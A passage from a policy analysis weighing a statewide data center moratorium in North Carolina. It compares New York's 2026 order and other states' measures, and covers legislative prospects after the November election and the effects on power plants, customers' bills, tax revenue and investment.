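- facilities used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care;
- the state's own AI research consortium.

Kosek and Lee (2026), in *New York Imposes One-Year Moratorium On Data Center Construction*, interpret the pause as also not covering permit renewals for projects under construction, though they warned that the department might interpret it more broadly. The department may ask applicants in writing whether they are planning a data center, to keep developers from avoiding the pause by disguising one as another kind of project.

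Hochul's office said the pause would last up to a year, but Jones Day's *New York Enacts First Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (2026) points out that the order sets no such limit. The pause ends when the state submits the study and its findings. The study must be finished within 12 months, but the pause would continue if the state were late.

Under Governor Hochul's order in New York, large data center projects can still go ahead if they already have their state permits or need only local ones. ABC11's *New York won't build big data centers for a year* (2026), an Associated Press story, is too broad in reporting that none could be built for up to a year. No court challenge to the order is known, so no judge has yet tested whether Hochul had the power to issue it.

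The table compares the order with three broader or longer proposals.

| | Smallest data center covered | Length | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's executive order | 50 megawatts | Until the state finishes its study, due within 12 months | Took effect on 14 July 2026 |
| New York legislature's bill | 20 megawatts | One year | Passed, but Hochul had not signed it when she issued the order |
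| North Carolina House Bill 1189 | 100 megawatts | Two years | Died in committee |
| NC WARN's petition | Any size | Two years | No public response from Stein is known |

Stein could sign a similar order, but its legal basis would be weaker. North Carolina's environmental policy act generally applies only to projects that use substantial public money or public land, so it usually wouldn't cover a privately financed data center on private land. Stein's lawyers would have to find authority in each permit law to delay applications.

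Hochul also had more political support. New York's legislature had passed a one-year moratorium by 44–16 in the Senate and 102–39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*. Her office said the bill was complex and needed more work. She was imposing a milder version of what legislators had already approved, whereas Stein would be imposing a measure that North Carolina's legislature had declined to debate on the floor.

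### What other states chose

Maine's legislature passed an 18-month moratorium on large data centers, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it in April 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *New York Becomes First State to Impose Data Center Moratorium*. Mills objected that it would have blocked a data center in a town that had struggled since its mill closed. Stein's office raised a similar concern about parts of North Carolina in its memo on tax breaks that month. An exemption for such places might have saved the Maine bill, but any exemption also leaves developers somewhere to build.

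Maryland Governor Wes Moore proposed rules for data centers in September without calling for a pause or ban (Willis and Wintrode, 2026, *Facing data center backlash, Moore lays out a plan*). New Jersey Governor Mikie Sherrill signed three bills on electricity costs in July. One provision creates a separate process for setting data centers' rates, according to an advocacy group's news release (readMedia, 2026, *Governor Hochul*). Attorney General Jeff Jackson and environmental groups had sought something similar in North Carolina.

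Stein has tried to make data centers pay more while letting companies build them, an approach closer to Moore's and Sherrill's than to Hochul's. Legislators or advocates have proposed moratoriums in at least a dozen states, but by July only New York had one in force.

### The legislature after the November election

Democrats won the North Carolina House on 3 November, ending 16 years of Republican control of both chambers. They will hold 71 seats to the Republicans' 48, with one unaffiliated member, according to The Charlotte Focal's *North Carolina Democrats Capture House Majority, Ending 16 Years of GOP Control* (2026). Republicans kept the Senate by 26 to 24, after Democrats gained four seats there (Campbell, *Democrats to take majority in NC House, fall short of Senate majority*, 2026).

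Democrats take control of the House in January 2027. House Bill 1189 died in committee under Republican leaders, but Democratic leaders could give a new version a hearing and a vote. Democrats may not agree on a freeze, however. Stein, who leads the party in the state, has not endorsed one, and many members represent places that want the tax revenue.

The Senate is the larger obstacle, although its Republican majority is narrow. If all 24 Democrats and one Republican supported a freeze, the vote would be 25–25, and Lieutenant Governor Rachel Hunt, a Democrat, could break the tie. But Republican leaders decide which bills reach the floor. In 2026 the Senate did not take a final vote even on Senate Bill 730, the milder bill that the Republican-controlled House had passed.

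Moore (2026) writes in *North Carolina Democrats pull off stunning House takeover* that divided control could produce "two years of gridlock". Gridlock would block a freeze, but it would also protect local moratoriums, because a Senate bill to restrict them would have to pass a Democratic House and survive Stein's veto. Rules on costs, water and noise have a better chance than a freeze because members of both parties have already voted for some.

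### Time to write rules

Supporters of a freeze argue that companies are building data centers faster than the state can regulate them. The Center for Progressive Reform's *North Carolina AI Roadmap Falls Short on Protections and Inclusivity* says the state has no environmental regulations specifically for data centers. General pollution laws still apply, but they were not written for a campus that has dozens of generators or uses as much water as a town.

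Regulators can write rules while construction continues, as the Commission did with its tariff in November. But a project approved in the meantime may escape the new rules, as some did under the local moratoriums. A statewide pause would prevent this for projects that did not yet have their approvals.

This argument supports a pause of about a year better than a two-year pause. The state's water study is due in December 2026, the Commission is already working on the unfinished parts of the tariff, and Duke must file its next resource plan in fall 2027. Legislators could extend a one-year pause if the work took longer. They would also need to say which rules they expected and who would write them. NC WARN's petition sets no schedule for that work, so the two years could pass with little progress.

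The argument is weakest for small data centers, which the petition would also stop. A 50-megawatt threshold like New York's would exempt them and still cover the projects that matter most to Duke's planning.

### Fewer unneeded power plants

A freeze would keep new data centers from adding to Duke's forecast while regulators find out how much of the demand already in it is real. A freeze from January 2027 to January 2029 would give the Commission roughly a year of evidence on how much power the data centers now under contract use.

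Those contracts also limit what a freeze could achieve. Customers with about half the demand in Duke's late-stage pipeline have already signed. If a freeze spared them, it would affect at most the other 7,600 megawatts, and probably much less, because that total includes factories and projects in other states.

A freeze on data centers would also not cancel the gas plants that the Commission's November order lets Duke pursue. To stop them, the Commission would have to refuse or delay the certificates Duke needs to build them, as it did with one gas turbine project in September. It could do that without a freeze by planning only for customers that have begun the process of connecting to the grid, which is the low-demand case in the governor's study.

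NC WARN could fairly reply that the Commission is unlikely to refuse new plants while data centers keep arriving and Duke must serve them. A freeze would give the Commission a stronger reason to refuse them, and a freeze combined with a delay in new plants would do more than either alone.

### Lower bills

Stopping data centers saves other customers money only if it also stops spending to serve those data centers. The example below uses the earlier illustrative figures for 1,000 megawatts of data centers and assumes they open two years late. The data centers would have paid $180 million a year in demand charges, and new gas plants to serve them would have cost $354 million in the first year and slightly less in the second. The household figures assume that Duke spreads the difference evenly over sales of 50 billion kilowatt-hours a year.

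| If the data centers open two years late | Effect on other customers over those two years | Household using 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month |
|---|---|---|
| They need new plants, and Duke delays the plants too | Save about $340 million | About $3.40 a month less |
| They need new plants, but Duke builds on the original schedule | Lose $360 million | $3.60 a month more |
| They could have used existing plants | Lose $360 million | $3.60 a month more |

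In the second case, other customers pay for partly idle plants while the state keeps the data centers away. This is the main financial danger of a freeze that excludes Duke's construction program. NC WARN is asking for the first case, since it wants to stop the plants as well, but Stein can't guarantee that outcome.

None of these effects would appear right away. A data center approved in 2027 might not open until 2030 or later, so stopping it would not reduce the rate increases that start on 1 January 2027, which the Commission approved to recover other spending.

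A freeze would also not change how costs are divided. If data centers pay too little under the November tariff, they will still pay too little when the freeze ends, unless the Commission has changed the tariff. Customers who care mainly about their bills may gain more from a stricter tariff, which could apply for the life of a contract.

### Lost investment

Business groups worry about losing projects for good. Gary Salamido of the North Carolina Chamber told Carolina Journal that "capital flows where it is wanted and stays where it's welcome". Business groups in New York made a similar complaint about Hochul's order (Hughes and Chayes, 2026, *Business groups say Hochul's pause on data centers could hurt New York*). Bisnow, a trade publication, valued the affected projects at $10 billion in its headline, *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development*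 (2026). North Carolina has more to lose, because Amazon plans to spend about that much on one campus in the state's Richmond County, while the AP noted that New York had not been a destination for the largest data centers.

Data center companies value speed most, and a two-year freeze would take it away. The Georgia finding that most data centers would have come without a tax exemption therefore gives little assurance that companies would still come despite a freeze, because it only measures how they respond to higher costs.

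Part of the loss would be tax revenue. At a 1% property tax rate, a county would lose about $10 million for each year that a $1 billion data center was delayed, before subtracting any grants to the company. The state and local governments would also lose about $28 million a year in sales tax on electricity for every 1,000 megawatts of data centers delayed, by the Commerce Department's estimates.

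Supporters of a freeze answer that data centers bring few jobs and receive large tax breaks. They are right about permanent jobs and the equipment exemption, but a freeze would still cause real losses for construction workers and rural counties. It could reduce these losses by letting a county opt out, as Mills might have preferred in Maine. But it would then protect fewer people from higher power costs, which extend beyond the county where a data center is built.

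### Projects moving to other states

State representatives David Willis and Jeff McNeely argued that if North Carolina does not build data centers, "it gets built somewhere else". That would still be a success for residents worried about noise or a town's water supply, but it might do nothing for the climate, since a data center in Georgia or Virginia may also run on gas. The objection is therefore more serious for NC WARN, which presents itself as a climate group, than for a neighborhood campaign.

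The group's best answer is that other states are considering limits too. If several large states adopted them, companies would have fewer places to build and more reason to accept strict terms. That has not happened yet. President Trump has warned states against regulating the AI industry, and most moratorium proposals have made little progress.

A North Carolina freeze might push some projects only a few miles, into South Carolina, where it would have no force. Duke also serves part of that state, and it plans its power plants for the two states together and divides the cost between them. A data center that moved over the state line would pay its property taxes in South Carolina but could still add to the cost of a system that North Carolina customers help pay for.
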